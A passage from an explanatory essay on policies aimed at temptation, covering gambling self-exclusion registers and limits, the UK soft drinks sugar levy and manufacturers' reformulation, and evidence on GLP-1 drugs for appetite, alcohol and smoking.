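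At 12 months, six months after the payments ended, only about half of those who had quit under the two schemes could still show by a saliva test that they had stayed off cigarettes. Only the reward groups still had clearly higher quit rates than usual care.

### From one casino to a national register

In self-exclusion, a gambler asks operators not to let them gamble for a set period, which removes the option instead of putting a price on it. The oldest schemes each covered a single casino, where staff had to recognize the person at the door. *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020) cites a review of such schemes in which 8 to 55 per cent of people got back into a casino they had excluded themselves from, and 12 to 75 per cent gambled somewhere else.

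A national register stops people who have excluded themselves from one licensed gambling operator from switching to another. A government authority has run Sweden's register, Spelpaus, since 2019, and every licensed site checks it each time someone tries to log in. Britain's Gamstop, which began in 2018, covers licensed online gambling. People exclude themselves for six months, one year or five years and can't cancel early.

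Gamstop (2026) reports that 614,738 people were on its register in July, more than half of them for five years, and that a record 12,236 joined in May. Under-25s now make up nearly a third of self-exclusions. Australia's much newer register had 35,135 active exclusions at the end of 2025, according to ACMA's *BetStop* (2026). Retail Times reports that a separate British scheme for betting shops has only about 9,000 members.

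Registers reach more of the people who need them than deposit contracts do, perhaps because joining is free. Håkansson and Komzia (2023), in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, surveyed 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year. Nine per cent had ever used the Spelpaus register, compared with 38 per cent of the 198 people with the most serious gambling problems.

People seem to sign up for self-exclusion when temptation is weakest. During the 2026 World Cup, Gamstop registrations typically fell while England were playing and rose afterwards, especially on the next working day. The beta-delta model would predict this pattern, although recent losses probably contributed.

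Most British banks also offer a block on card payments to gambling companies, and removing it usually takes 48 or 72 hours. In the model, this delay puts the pleasure of gambling in the future, where beta shrinks it along with the harm, so the person faces the same choice as someone planning a day ahead. The block relies on merchant codes, which identify the type of business being paid, so it fails if a gambling company uses the wrong code.

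### Gambling while excluded

In the Swedish survey, 49 per cent of people who had excluded themselves said they had gambled during the exclusion, up from 38 per cent in a somewhat different sample in 2020. These figures probably overstate how often self-exclusion fails, because the survey left out anyone who had given up gambling for the whole year and counted lottery tickets bought in grocery shops, which the register doesn't cover.

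Gamstop's own figures are lower. About 8 per cent of its users have bet with unlicensed operators, according to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025). Focus Gaming News reported that in an earlier survey of 1,703 users, 471 still gambled in some form, most of them in person. People for whom Gamstop worked may be more likely to answer its surveys.

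The evidence that self-exclusion reduces harm is encouraging but weak. In a 2024 evaluation by the research company Ipsos, three in four Gamstop users said they no longer gambled online, and 48 per cent said they no longer gambled at all (Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results*). These figures are self-reported, and many people sign up when their gambling is at its worst and would probably have eased anyway.

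Randomized trials could settle this, but *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm*, a review of 166 studies, found only eight such trials. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes one by Caillon and colleagues, in which at-risk online gamblers were excluded for seven days. The exclusion did not reduce the time or money they spent gambling in the short term, but a week is a poor test because self-exclusion can last five years. The same review cites a study in which symptoms of problem gambling fell after six months of exclusion, but fell less among the fifth of participants who had tried to get around the exclusion.

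Unlicensed sites are the largest gap in self-exclusion, and many of their owners advertise them as "non-Gamstop casinos" to attract people on the register. Research for the Gambling Commission found that searches for sites outside Gamstop are one of the main routes to illegal gambling, according to Gambling.com's *Gambling Commission: Access Friction Pushes Players To Illegal Sites* (2026). SBC News (2026) reports that the Commission's data to February 2026 showed no clear upward trend in the use of illegal sites, but more visitors now hide their location, which makes the trend hard to measure.

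Self-exclusion may protect the most vulnerable people least. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* found that Swedish patients who gambled despite self-exclusion were more likely to have other psychiatric conditions, and that they most often did so through unlicensed sites.

Self-exclusion has gaps in legal gambling too. The Australian bookmaker Palmerbet supplied inaccurate details for an excluded customer, who kept access for another 18 months (Evans (2026), in *BetStop failures put Palmerbet’s self exclusion controls under scrutiny*). Gamstop does not cover National Lottery draws, and *Coroner Urges National Lottery To Join GAMSTOP* (2026) reports that a coroner asked the regulator to change this after a gambling-related death.

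### Voluntary and mandatory limits

A gambler who doesn't want to stop can instead set a limit on deposits or losses. More than a million British players have done so during Safer Gambling Week campaigns over the past decade, according to Evans (2026), in *More than one million UK players set deposit limits*. That number is weak evidence of reduced harm, because a limit well above what someone normally spends changes nothing. In a 2019 trial, Ekaterina Ivanova and colleagues randomly prompted new online slot players in Finland to set a deposit limit. The prompted players were much more likely to set one than the control group, but the two groups lost about the same amount.

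Mandatory limits, such as Norway's cap on losses, also cover people who don't expect to overspend. But they restrict people who don't have a gambling problem, and a cap generous enough for a rich gambler may still let a poor one lose a ruinous amount. They also need a shared register, for the same reason self-exclusion does. During the pandemic, Sweden capped weekly deposits for online casino games at 5,000 kronor, but the cap applied to each company separately, so a gambler could open an account with another company. Germany's standard limit of €1,000 a month applies across all licensed online operators.

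Britain will phase in a more selective measure, financial risk assessments for online gamblers who spend heavily, according to *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments* (Dawson, 2026). The assessments target the people most likely to be in trouble, but the Gambling Commission's research found that wariness of data checks pushes some gamblers towards illegal sites.

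German law requires gambling operators to exclude customers who appear to be at risk of addiction or are betting beyond their means, and it allows relatives to request an exclusion. *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* (Meyer, 2025) found that operators and relatives together accounted for only 3.2 per cent of the 303,876 exclusions recorded for 2024. The share was 0.7 per cent in privately owned gambling halls and 11.1 per cent in casinos, nearly half of which are state-run.

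Meyer suspects that casinos have a conflict of interest, since one study attributed about 60 per cent of German casinos' turnover to people with gambling problems. Researchers who sent excluded test players to gambling halls found that 28 per cent of the halls let them play. A fixed cap enforced by a central computer doesn't depend on a company's willingness to turn away its highest-spending customers.

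### Whether the earlier self should win

A commitment device lets a person's earlier preference overrule a later one, and it isn't obvious why the earlier one should prevail. A smoker with a cigarette in her hand really wants it, and her plan the day before not to smoke was only a different preference. The economist Thomas Schelling described a woman who asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during labour even if she begs for it, and it is hard to be confident that the doctor should follow that request.

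One reply is that the tempted self wants much less than it seems to. In the beta-delta example, the smoker wants today's cigarette but not tomorrow's, which she values at 7 units of pleasure against 8.4 of harm. Tomorrow she will want that day's cigarette but not the next day's, so she never wants to be a smoker.

She would even accept a ban that started immediately, provided it lasted long enough. She loses 1.6 units (10 − 8.4) by giving up today's cigarette but gains 1.4 (8.4 − 7) for each later one prevented. At one cigarette a day, a three-day ban leaves her 1.2 units better off, even as she judges it while tempted.

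This reply works for a recurring temptation. It doesn't cover people who have learned something or changed, such as the woman who now knows how much labour hurts, or a gambler who signed up for five years at 20 and has recovered by 23. It also offers little comfort to the 54 Filipino smokers who lost their deposits, because they had misjudged beforehand what the penalty would achieve.

The people who run a register can't reliably distinguish a relapse from a genuine change of mind, but the register's rules can reduce the harm from either mistake. A waiting period screens out impulsive requests and still lets people act on a settled decision, although someone with a severe addiction may wait it out. Germany combines a waiting period with a minimum term. An exclusion there normally lasts at least a year, and ending it requires a written application to a public authority. The authority must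 tell any relatives who requested the exclusion, so that they can ask for a new one.

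## Sugary drinks: taxes that change the recipe

Self-exclusion protects only the people who sign up for it and leaves the games unchanged. Britain's tax on sugary drinks changed the product for everyone, including people who never noticed the tax, because manufacturers could avoid paying it by taking out sugar. A 330 ml can of ordinary cola contains about 35 grams of sugar, more than the 30 grams that British health advice sets as an adult's daily maximum.

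### A flat tax and a tiered levy

More than 90 countries now tax sugary drinks, according to Leibinger, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of tiered soft drink taxes in Europe*. A flat tax charges the same amount per litre however much sugar the drink contains, so a manufacturer can't reduce the tax by cutting the sugar. Philadelphia, for example, charges 1.5 cents an ounce, or about 51 cents a litre. Such a tax works because sellers pass it on in the shop price, and some customers then buy less or choose something else.

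The UK's Soft Drinks Industry Levy, announced in March 2016 and introduced in April 2018, has tiers. The table compares the rates in force since April 2026, taken from the UK government's *Check if your drink is liable for the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, with a hypothetical flat tax at the levy's higher rate.

| Sugar per 100 ml | Flat tax per litre | UK levy per litre |
|---|---|---|
| 15 g | 27.8p | 27.8p |
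| 10 g | 27.8p | 27.8p |
| 7.9 g | 27.8p | 20.8p |
| 5 g | 27.8p | 20.8p |
| 4.9 g | 27.8p | nothing |

A manufacturer that cuts a drink's sugar from 10 g to 4.9 g per 100 ml saves 27.8p a litre in levy, or £2.78 million a year on sales of 10 million litres. If it kept the sugar and passed the whole levy on to customers, the drink would sell for about 33p a litre more, including value-added tax, or 67p more for a two-litre bottle.

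The tax savings from cutting sugar come in jumps. Going from 5 g to 4.9 g saves 20.8p a litre, while going from 15 g to 8 g saves nothing. In *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, Brogaard and Vyas (2026) of the Institute for Fiscal Studies argue that a tax should instead rise steadily with sugar, since the harm presumably does.

Dickson, Gehrsitz and Kemp (2023), in *Does a Spoonful of Sugar Levy Help the Calories Go Down?*, see an advantage in a tax that jumps at set sugar levels. A company that halves the sugar in its drinks on its own risks losing customers to a sweeter rival. But if drinks below a threshold are untaxed, every company has the same target, so each can expect its rivals to make the same change.

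### What British manufacturers did

Most of them aimed just below the threshold. The average sugar content of drinks covered by the levy, weighted by sales, fell from 3.8 g to 2.1 g per 100 ml between 2015 and 2020, a drop of 46 per cent, according to HMRC and HM Treasury's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy consultation* (2025). About 65 per cent of the drinks above 5 g per 100 ml in 2015 were below it by 2019. The 65 per cent is a share of products on supermarket websites, not of litres sold, so a little-known lemonade counts as much as Coca-Cola.

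The levy raised £240 million in its first year, less than half of the £520 million officials had originally forecast. Revenue fell short because manufacturers had removed sugar from their drinks, so the shortfall was less of a disappointment than it would have been for a tobacco tax.

Dickson and colleagues worked out how much of the benefit came from these new recipes, which economists call reformulation. They used weekly sales from about 45,000 shops and the sugar content of the 100 leading brands. When a brand changed its recipe, the calories people got from it fell by about half within two months, while its price and sales hardly changed. Companies did not advertise the change, and many customers probably missed it. Reformulation accounted for about 84 per cent of the calories the levy removed, and nearly all of it happened before anyone paid the levy.

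The remaining 16 per cent came from higher prices. Coca-Cola, Pepsi, Monster and Red Bull kept the sugar in their standard versions. The price of full-sugar cola rose by 36p a litre in large bottles and 41p in small ones, although the levy, including value-added tax, was only 29p a litre. Part of the rise came from smaller bottles, such as the 1.5-litre Coke that replaced the 1.75-litre one in some shops. Sales of full-sugar cola in large bottles fell by about a fifth, and diet cola gained most of those lost sales. Sales of full-sugar energy drinks in small packs kept growing despite the tax.

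Kemp worked for AG Barr, the drinks company that supplied the sales data, and the industry benefits if manufacturers get credit for most of the improvement. But Leibinger and colleagues, who had no such connection, also found a large effect using different data. They compared the UK with a weighted mix of European countries that had no soft drinks tax. By 2022 British drinks contained 1.7 g less sugar per 100 ml than expected from this comparison.

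The same method found no significant effect in France, Portugal or Ireland, whose taxes also rise with sugar content. The most likely explanation is that the British rates were higher, since a small tax saving may not justify a new recipe. The estimates for the other countries are imprecise, though, and the one for Ireland doesn't rule out a modest effect. Walsh (2026) reports in *Ireland's sugar tax on soft drinks worked* that Irish researchers have since concluded that their tax worked and should go up.

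### Prices and sales elsewhere

*Outcomes Following Taxation of Sugar-Sweetened Beverages* (Andreyeva, Marple and colleagues, 2022) combined 62 studies of taxes around the world. Sellers passed on 82 per cent of the tax on average, and sales of taxed drinks fell by 15 per cent. The price elasticity was −1.59, compared with about −0.4 for cigarettes. People cut back on taxed drinks much more than on cigarettes for the same percentage rise in price, perhaps because untaxed drinks are usually sold nearby.

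The review's best estimate was that people said they drank 18 per cent less, a slightly larger fall than in sales. The margin of error ran from a fall of 38 per cent to a rise of 1 per cent, so the change was not statistically significant. The review found only 13 studies that measured consumption, and rated 10 of them as low quality.

Newer studies mostly agree that sales fall when sugary drinks are taxed. In 2024 Scott Kaplan and colleagues reported that taxes in five American cities had raised prices by 33 per cent and cut purchases by 33 per cent. *Fiscal Policy for Health* covers 74 countries and territories from 2010 to 2024 and links the taxes to about 10 per cent lower soft drink sales per person.

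However, the total volume of soft drinks sold is a poor measure of whether a tax like Britain's works. *Breaking the obesity-cancer link*, a review of obesity policies, reports that a year after the levy began, British households bought over a third less of the most sugary drinks but the same total volume of soft drinks, so a study that measured only volume would have shown no effect.

Rummo, Echenique and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of sugary drink taxes on beverage calories purchased*, found that the taxes had no overall effect on drink calories per drive-through order at 60 Taco Bell restaurants in five taxed areas of the United States, compared with similar restaurants elsewhere. This is weaker evidence against the taxes than it appears, because 47 of the restaurants were in Cook County, Illinois, which repealed its tax after four months. Earlier research also found that restaurants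 in three of the other areas did not noticeably raise their prices. Still, a tax that works by raising prices can't do much when a drink is sold as part of a meal whose price hasn't changed.

Shoppers can also avoid a city's tax by buying drinks outside the city. In Philadelphia, Christina Roberto and colleagues found that sales of taxed drinks fell by 51 per cent, or 38 per cent after subtracting the increase in neighbouring areas. Stephan Seiler and colleagues, using different data, put the two figures at 46 and 22 per cent. Kaplan's group found no significant increase in sales across the borders of its five cities, so the size of this effect is uncertain and probably depends on how close the untaxed shops are. A national tax is harder to avoid this way, and shoppers have no reason to try if the manufacturer has already changed the recipe to avoid the tax.

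### Why effects on weight are hard to establish

The levy's effect on body weight is harder to measure than its effect on sales. Shops record sales immediately, but weight changes slowly and depends on everything a person eats and does. The expected change is also small. Dickson and colleagues estimate that the levy removed about 6,600 calories per person a year, or 18 a day, which is less than 1 per cent of what an adult eats. They calculate that this could take two to four pounds off an overweight adult if nothing else changed.

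Dietary surveys suggest a larger drop in sugar. *Expert Comment*, from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, reports that within a year of the levy, children were consuming almost a teaspoon less sugar a day and adults more than two teaspoons less. Two teaspoons contain over 30 calories, so some of the adults' reduction probably came from other parts of their diet or had other causes.

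The best-known study of the levy and weight is *Associations between trajectories of obesity prevalence in English primary school children* (Rogers, Cummins and colleagues, 2023). English schools weigh and measure about a million children a year, in the first and last years of primary school. Rogers and colleagues projected the pre-announcement trend in obesity to November 2019 and compared the projection with the actual rates.

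Among girls aged 10 and 11, obesity was 1.6 percentage points below the trend, a relative reduction of 8 per cent. This would mean about 5,200 fewer girls with obesity, though the rate had still risen slightly. The difference was larger in schools in poor areas. There was no overall change among boys of that age or among children aged 4 and 5.

These results call for caution. Boys drank more sugary drinks than girls before the levy, so they should have benefited at least as much. In the least deprived areas, obesity among older boys was 1.6 points above the trend, and it is hard to see how removing sugar could have caused that. The overall difference for girls is no longer significant if the trend is projected from 2018, when the levy took effect. Rogers and colleagues reply that most recipes had changed by then, which is true, but a gradual change in the product makes it harder to know when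 to look for an effect. The levy also applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group of English children without it.

Results from other countries are mixed as well. A Mexican study found a small fall in overweight and obesity among teenage girls but not boys. Some American studies have linked city taxes to lower body weight, while others have found no overall effect.

A randomized trial gives better evidence that removing sugar from drinks can reduce weight gain. In a study published in 2012, Janne de Ruyter and colleagues gave 641 Dutch children one small drink a day for 18 months. Half the children got a sugary version and half got a sugar-free one that tasted much the same. The sugar-free group gained about a kilogram less. But the sugary drink contained 104 calories, nearly six times the average daily reduction from the British levy, so the levy's effect on the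 whole population could be real but too small to detect.

The benefit may appear sooner in teeth, because sugar damages them directly. The UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025) cites a relative reduction of 12 per cent in children's hospital admissions to remove decayed teeth, and of 28.6 per cent among those under five.

### The sweetness remains

Stevia, aspartame and sucralose don't count as sugar under the British levy, and most reformulated drinks use sweeteners to keep their taste. The levy therefore removed much of the harmful sugar but left the sweetness that attracts people. Germany's tax, which parliament passed in November 2026 and which starts in 2028, also exempts drinks with non-sugar sweeteners, according to FoodBev Media's *Germany approves sugar tax on drinks from 2028*.

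The evidence so far is mildly reassuring about the worry that constant sweetness keeps up an appetite for sugary food. Eva Čad and colleagues assigned 180 adults to six months of diets with low, medium or high amounts of sweet-tasting food, and found no difference in how much they liked sweetness afterwards. The same evidence suggests that less sweet drinks would not have weakened the appetite either. Drugs that act on appetite are a more direct way to weaken it.

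Another worry is that people make up for the lost sugar with chocolate or cakes. An American study of household purchases found that they did not do so after prices rose. In Britain, most people kept buying the same drink, so they had little reason to look for a replacement.

### What poorer households pay

Poorer households tend to buy more sugary drinks, and any given tax takes a larger share of their income. Reformulation reduces this burden. If a manufacturer cuts the sugar in its lemonade to avoid the tax, a family that usually buys it gets less sugar at the same price. Under a flat tax, the family would have to pay more or change what it buys. But a levy that companies avoid raises little money to spend on poorer families.

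Whether the remaining burden is unfair depends partly on whether people are buying what they really want. Brogaard and Vyas cite an estimate that the average American household would buy 38 to 48 per cent fewer soft drinks if it had perfect self-control and a dietitian's knowledge. For someone with strong present bias, a tax can work like a commitment device they did not have to arrange. But the tax also falls on people who know the risks and have decided that an occasional cola is worth them.

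### The 2028 extension

Because so many manufacturers had cut sugar to just below 5 g, the British government proposed in April 2025 to lower the threshold to 4 g from April 2027. It also proposed taxing bottled milkshakes and other sweetened milk drinks, which it had originally exempted to protect children's calcium intake.

Public health organizations supported the lower threshold. Drinks companies accused the government of unfairly changing the target. They said that many recipes could not be changed further, for technical reasons or because customers would not accept it, and that a bottle deposit scheme would already be adding to their costs in 2027. Some also complained that ministers were taxing drinks but not cakes. Yet several producers said they would consider changing their recipes if the threshold fell. The industry also showed no obvious signs of trouble, with record sales by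 value in 2025, according to West (2026), in *UK soft drinks sector saw inflation-busting ‘record’ year in 2025*.

In November 2025 ministers settled on a threshold of 4.5 g and moved the start to 1 January 2028. They kept milk drinks in the plan, with an allowance for the sugar naturally in milk. HMRC's *Changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2026) invited technical comments on the draft law until September 2026. Under the new threshold, a drink with 4.9 g of sugar needs to cut only about a tenth of it to avoid the tax. Of the 866 products officials had counted between 4 g and 4.9 g, 221 were already below 4.5 g.

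Brogaard and Vyas expect the extension to remove about 0.3 calories per person a day, compared with 18 for the original levy. In their model, sugar from soft drinks falls by 2.1 per cent if no company changes its recipe, but by only 1.1 per cent if 65 per cent of the newly covered products change, as the government assumes. Companies whose drinks are closest to the levy's sugar threshold remove a little sugar and keep their prices down, so their customers no longer have a reason to switch to diet drinks. Reformulation worked so well in 2018 because companies had to remove much more sugar to avoid the levy.

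The extension also does nothing about the sweetest drinks, which become slightly cheaper relative to the rest. Drinks above 8 g make up 16 per cent of the soft drinks bought by households with the most sugar in their diets, compared with 5 per cent for those with the least. The government had considered a higher rate or a third tier for these drinks, perhaps starting at 10 g, and some academics wanted one. It dropped both ideas before the public consultation, citing discussions with stakeholders and its existing plan to raise the rates with inflation.

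That choice probably gave up a larger cut in sugar than the half gram did. Brogaard and Vyas calculate that adding 7p a litre to the higher rate would cut as much sugar on average as the whole extension, and nearly 50 per cent more among the households that consume the most. Ministers have promised the industry no further changes to the levy in this Parliament, which can last until 2029.

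## GLP-1 drugs: changing the drive itself

Some drugs first developed for diabetes reduce appetite, so people want less of the same food. A sugar tax, by contrast, can change a drink but not the appetite for sweetness. The best-known of these drugs are semaglutide, sold as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for obesity, and tirzepatide, sold as Mounjaro and Zepbound. Both mimic the hormone GLP-1 (glucagon-like peptide-1).

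### A fullness signal that lasts for days

Cells in the small intestine release GLP-1 when food arrives. The hormone makes the pancreas release more insulin if blood sugar is high, slows the emptying of the stomach and makes people feel fuller. An enzyme destroys it within minutes. The drug semaglutide mimics GLP-1 but resists that enzyme and binds to a protein in the blood, so half of a dose is still there after a week. An ethologist might call semaglutide a supernormal stimulus for the body's fullness system. Another drug, tirzepatide, also activates the receptor for a second gut hormone, GIP.

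In people, the effect on eating is well established. *Nutrition Strategies for Next-Generation Incretin Therapies* describes a British trial in which 30 adults with obesity took semaglutide for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12. At the end of each period, they spent a day eating as much as they liked. They ate 24 per cent less on semaglutide than on the placebo, or about 725 fewer kilocalories. Slower stomach emptying can't fully explain this kind of result, because the body develops tolerance to that effect within weeks, while people on the drugs usually keep losing weight for a year or more.

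How GLP-1 drugs act on the brain is clearer in animals than in people. Mice without GLP-1 receptors in their neurons lose hardly any weight on liraglutide, an older GLP-1 drug. In rodents, alcohol normally triggers the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, and GLP-1 drugs reduce that release. In brain scans of patients with alcohol problems, exenatide, another older GLP-1 drug, weakened the response to alcohol cues in the ventral striatum, a reward area. Such scans can't show whether dopamine was responsible.

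### Food noise

Many patients say the drugs reduce their "food noise" (persistent, intrusive thoughts about food). *What Is Food Noise?*, a 2023 paper, gives examples such as feeling tempted to check delivery apps several times a day, or thinking about the next meal while still eating this one. According to *GLP-1 Receptor Agonists and Weight Loss*, the sight or smell of food can trigger or intensify these thoughts, but they can also start without an outside cue. A drug that reduces them might therefore protect people from shop displays and advertisements as well as from hunger.

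Researchers have only recently tried to measure food noise. *Food Noise in Obesity* (Ortiz-Martínez, 2026) reviews the two dedicated questionnaires, one of which has just five questions. Neither has a cutoff score for problematic food noise, and there isn't enough evidence that either can detect the effect of treatment. A survey of 550 semaglutide users, sponsored by Novo Nordisk, which makes the drug, reported in 2025 that 62 per cent had thought about food constantly before treatment and 16 per cent did so during it. The pre-treatment figure relied on users' memories, and the survey had no comparison group.

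### What users buy

Sylvia Hristakeva, Jūra Liaukonytė and Leo Feler measured spending without relying on people's memory, using purchase records that about 150,000 American households share with the market research company Numerator. They asked who in each household had taken a GLP-1 drug and when, then compared spending changes in households that had started one with those in similar households that had not.

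Household grocery spending fell by 5.3 per cent within six months of GLP-1 adoption, and by 8.2 per cent in higher-income households, according to the abstract in Human Progress' *GLP-1 Medication Adoption Is Changing Consumer Food Demand*. Spending on savoury snacks fell by 10.1 per cent, and yogurt was the only category with a statistically significant rise. McKinsey's *GLP-1s bite into snack and drink sales* charts figures from an earlier draft, in which spending fell by 7.0 per cent on cookies, 6.8 per cent on soft drinks and 3.5 per cent on sweets and chocolate. Spending at fast-food restaurants and coffee shops also fell.

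These falls are smaller than the 24 per cent in the British trial partly because they cover whole households. If one person in a family of three eats 24 per cent less and the others don't change, the family eats 8 per cent less. Many users also take low doses or stop early.

About a third of users stopped taking the weight-loss drug during the study, and their households' food spending went back to its earlier level. Their baskets became slightly less healthy than before they started, partly because they bought more sweets and chocolate. This suggests that the drug caused much of the earlier change in their shopping, although some people may have started a diet when they started the drug and given it up when they stopped.

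### Alcohol

Patients taking the drugs for diabetes or obesity also reported losing interest in drinking. In the first randomized trial to follow this up, 127 people in Copenhagen who wanted treatment for alcohol use disorder received exenatide or a placebo for six months. Only 58 finished, and the drug did not reduce heavy drinking overall.

The results with semaglutide are better. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave low doses of the drug or a placebo for nine weeks to 48 people who weren't trying to cut down. Before treatment and again near the end, each person was given their favourite drink in a laboratory and could earn money by waiting up to 50 minutes to start drinking. They then had two hours to drink freely. Among the 25 people with complete measurements, those on semaglutide drank less than those on the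 placebo, but the drug did not affect whether people drank at all or how long they waited.

The results at home were similar. People on semaglutide drank on just as many days but had fewer drinks on those days, and the fall in their average daily consumption was not statistically significant.

*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of semaglutide, also in Copenhagen, in 108 people with obesity who wanted help with their drinking. Everyone was offered cognitive behavioural therapy, and half received semaglutide, building up to the full weight-loss dose. At the start, participants drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. After six months, this had fallen by about 12 days with semaglutide and 8 with placebo.

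People often misreport their drinking, so a blood marker of recent alcohol use is valuable. The placebo group said they had cut their alcohol intake by almost half, but on average their marker had not changed. Perhaps they understated their drinking, or had already cut down before the first blood sample. In the semaglutide group the marker fell substantially, which is good evidence that the drug had an effect.

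How it did so is less certain. Nausea, which can put people off alcohol, affected 57 per cent of the semaglutide group and 7 per cent of the placebo group. Many patients would also have been able to tell from the nausea which treatment they were getting. Five people in the placebo group left the trial because they had obtained a prescription for semaglutide. Klausen and colleagues doubt that nausea explains the result, because the nausea was mostly temporary. Patients who lost more weight also tended to cut down their drinking more.

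A trial of semaglutide tablets gives some evidence that the drug can reduce drinking without weight loss. According to AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026), Joseph Schacht and colleagues treated 50 people for eight weeks, and heavy drinking days fell even though the two groups' weight changes did not differ significantly. But the tablets failed on the trial's main measure, craving in response to alcohol cues in the laboratory, and did not significantly reduce average drinks per day. Trials that measure many things usually find some improvements by luck, so the positive results need to be replicated.

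Larger studies of medical records also favour the drugs. *Repurposing Semaglutide and Liraglutide for Alcohol Use Disorder* (Lähteenvuo, Tiihonen and colleagues, 2024) found that people went to hospital for alcohol-related reasons much less often while taking GLP-1 drugs than at other times. The study compared people with themselves, so fixed differences such as genes can't explain the result, but people may have started the drugs when they were also looking after themselves better in other ways.

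Singh and Das (2026) point out in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* that no randomized trial has shown lasting abstinence or any benefit that continues after treatment. A larger trial among American veterans, with 18 sites, was announced in July 2026.

### Smoking, other drugs and gambling

The case for GLP-1 drugs as a treatment for smoking is much weaker. Rennie (2026), in *Can Ozempic or Wegovy Help You Quit Smoking?*, describes three randomized trials:

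| Drug | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exenatide, with nicotine patches for everyone | 84 | 46.3% had quit at six weeks, against 26.8% on placebo; could be chance |
| Dulaglutide, with the anti-smoking drug varenicline for everyone | 255 | 63% had quit at 12 weeks, against 65% on placebo; 32% in both groups at one year |
| Semaglutide | 24 people not trying to quit | No difference in cigarettes per day; less craving |

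Dulaglutide, another GLP-1 drug, had the largest trial and most clearly failed to help people quit smoking. It prevented weight gain while people were taking it, which could matter to smokers who fear gaining weight if they quit, but by the end of the year the two groups had gained about the same amount. The semaglutide trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Among the few smokers in the alcohol trials, the 13 in Hendershot's trial smoked less on semaglutide, while the 31 in Klausen's showed no difference.

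There is even less evidence for other drugs. In Schacht's trial, cannabis users who took semaglutide used cannabis on fewer days, but this was a secondary result in part of a small sample. In 2021 Gustavo Angarita and colleagues gave 13 people with cocaine use disorder a single dose of exenatide, and it did not reduce how much cocaine they took in the laboratory. Trials on opioids are under way.

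The evidence on gambling and compulsive shopping is mainly patients' stories and social media posts, the weakest kind. People who notice a surprising change are more likely to write about it than people who notice nothing. The drugs also failed to help smokers in the best trial available, so they may not weaken every compulsion.

### Weight, dropout and price

The evidence that GLP-1 drugs reduce body weight is very strong. In the main trial of semaglutide for obesity, people lost 14.9 per cent of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4 per cent on placebo. When Louis Aronne and colleagues compared the two leading drugs directly in 2025, people lost 20.2 per cent on tirzepatide and 13.7 per cent on semaglutide. Semaglutide also cut heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20 per cent in a trial of 17,604 people who had heart disease and were overweight or obese, but did not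 have diabetes.

People usually regain the weight when they stop taking the drugs. In 2026, Sam West and colleagues combined 37 studies of weight-loss drugs and found that people regained 0.4 kilograms a month on average after stopping, which would return them to their starting weight in under two years. Patricia Rodriguez and colleagues studied 125,474 Americans who began a GLP-1 drug and found that 65 per cent of those without diabetes had stopped within a year. Side effects are one reason people stop. Most are digestive, such as nausea, vomiting and constipation, but the drugs can also cause gallstones and, rarely, inflammation of the pancreas.

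The drugs are also expensive. Wegovy's American list price was about $1,350 a month for years, although by late 2025 patients could buy it directly from the manufacturer for $349 a month. Even that is a lot for a treatment that may have to continue for life. Cheaper copies are arriving in countries where semaglutide's patent has expired, including India and China.

Use has still grown quickly. In Gallup's surveys, the share of American adults who said they took such injections to lose weight rose from 5.8 per cent in early 2024 to 12.4 per cent in 2025. Adult obesity fell from 39.9 per cent in 2022 to 37.0 per cent in 2025. The drugs probably contributed, but a national trend in self-reported weight can't establish how much.

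### How food companies are adapting

Food companies have mostly responded by selling to the drugs' users. In 2024 Nestlé launched Vital Pursuit, a range of high-protein frozen meals in small portions. Conagra began labelling some of its Healthy Choice meals "GLP-1 friendly", a phrase that American food law doesn't define. Danone introduced a yogurt drink for people worried about losing muscle along with fat. Yogurt was a sensible choice, since it is one of the few foods users haven't cut back on.

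It is harder to tell how much the drugs are changing ordinary products. The blog post *Ozempic is Reshaping the Fast Food Industry* links them to companies adding protein across their brands, and to a warning by Greggs, a British bakery chain, of "flatlining profits". But protein was already fashionable, and the companies mostly blame inflation and low consumer confidence.

Small, filling meals are a fairly benign adaptation. Food engineered to appeal to people whose appetite the drugs have dulled would be more worrying. The journalist Tomas Weber reported in 2024 that Mattson, which develops products for large food companies, was already studying what GLP-1 users want to eat. There is no good evidence that anyone has found a food that overcomes the drugs. Finding one should be difficult, because the drugs reduce appetite for many foods at once, whereas people who get used to one flavour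 can still be drawn to another.

### Restored control or a treated symptom

Supporters of the drugs say they give people back control over what they eat. Someone who has wanted to eat less for twenty years, and now does, is acting on their own preference. A weekly injection works a little like a commitment device, since one decision made in a calm moment affects every meal for days. Unlike the deposit contracts that some smokers signed, under which they lost money if they smoked, the injection weakens the temptation itself.

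Critics reply that the food is to blame. Human genes have hardly changed since the 1970s, while obesity has become far more common, so the environment must have changed. On this view, patients taking the drugs spend money and endure nausea to withstand products that companies designed to be hard to resist. David Kessler, who led the US Food and Drug Administration when it tried to regulate cigarettes, has taken a GLP-1 drug. In his 2025 book *Diet, Drugs, and Dopamine*, he treats the drugs as a valuable tool but still holds the food industry responsible for making its products addictive.

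Neither argument refutes the other. A person can be ill because of what companies sell and still benefit from treatment, as smokers with lung cancer do. "Restoring control" also slightly overstates what the drugs do, because they reduce the desire for healthy food too, and many people lose the control when they stop taking them. *Food noise as a missing piece in obesity treatment* proposes using the period on the drug to teach cooking and ways of coping with cravings, and calls for trials of whether people could then stop safely. If they could, the claim that the drugs restore control would be much stronger.

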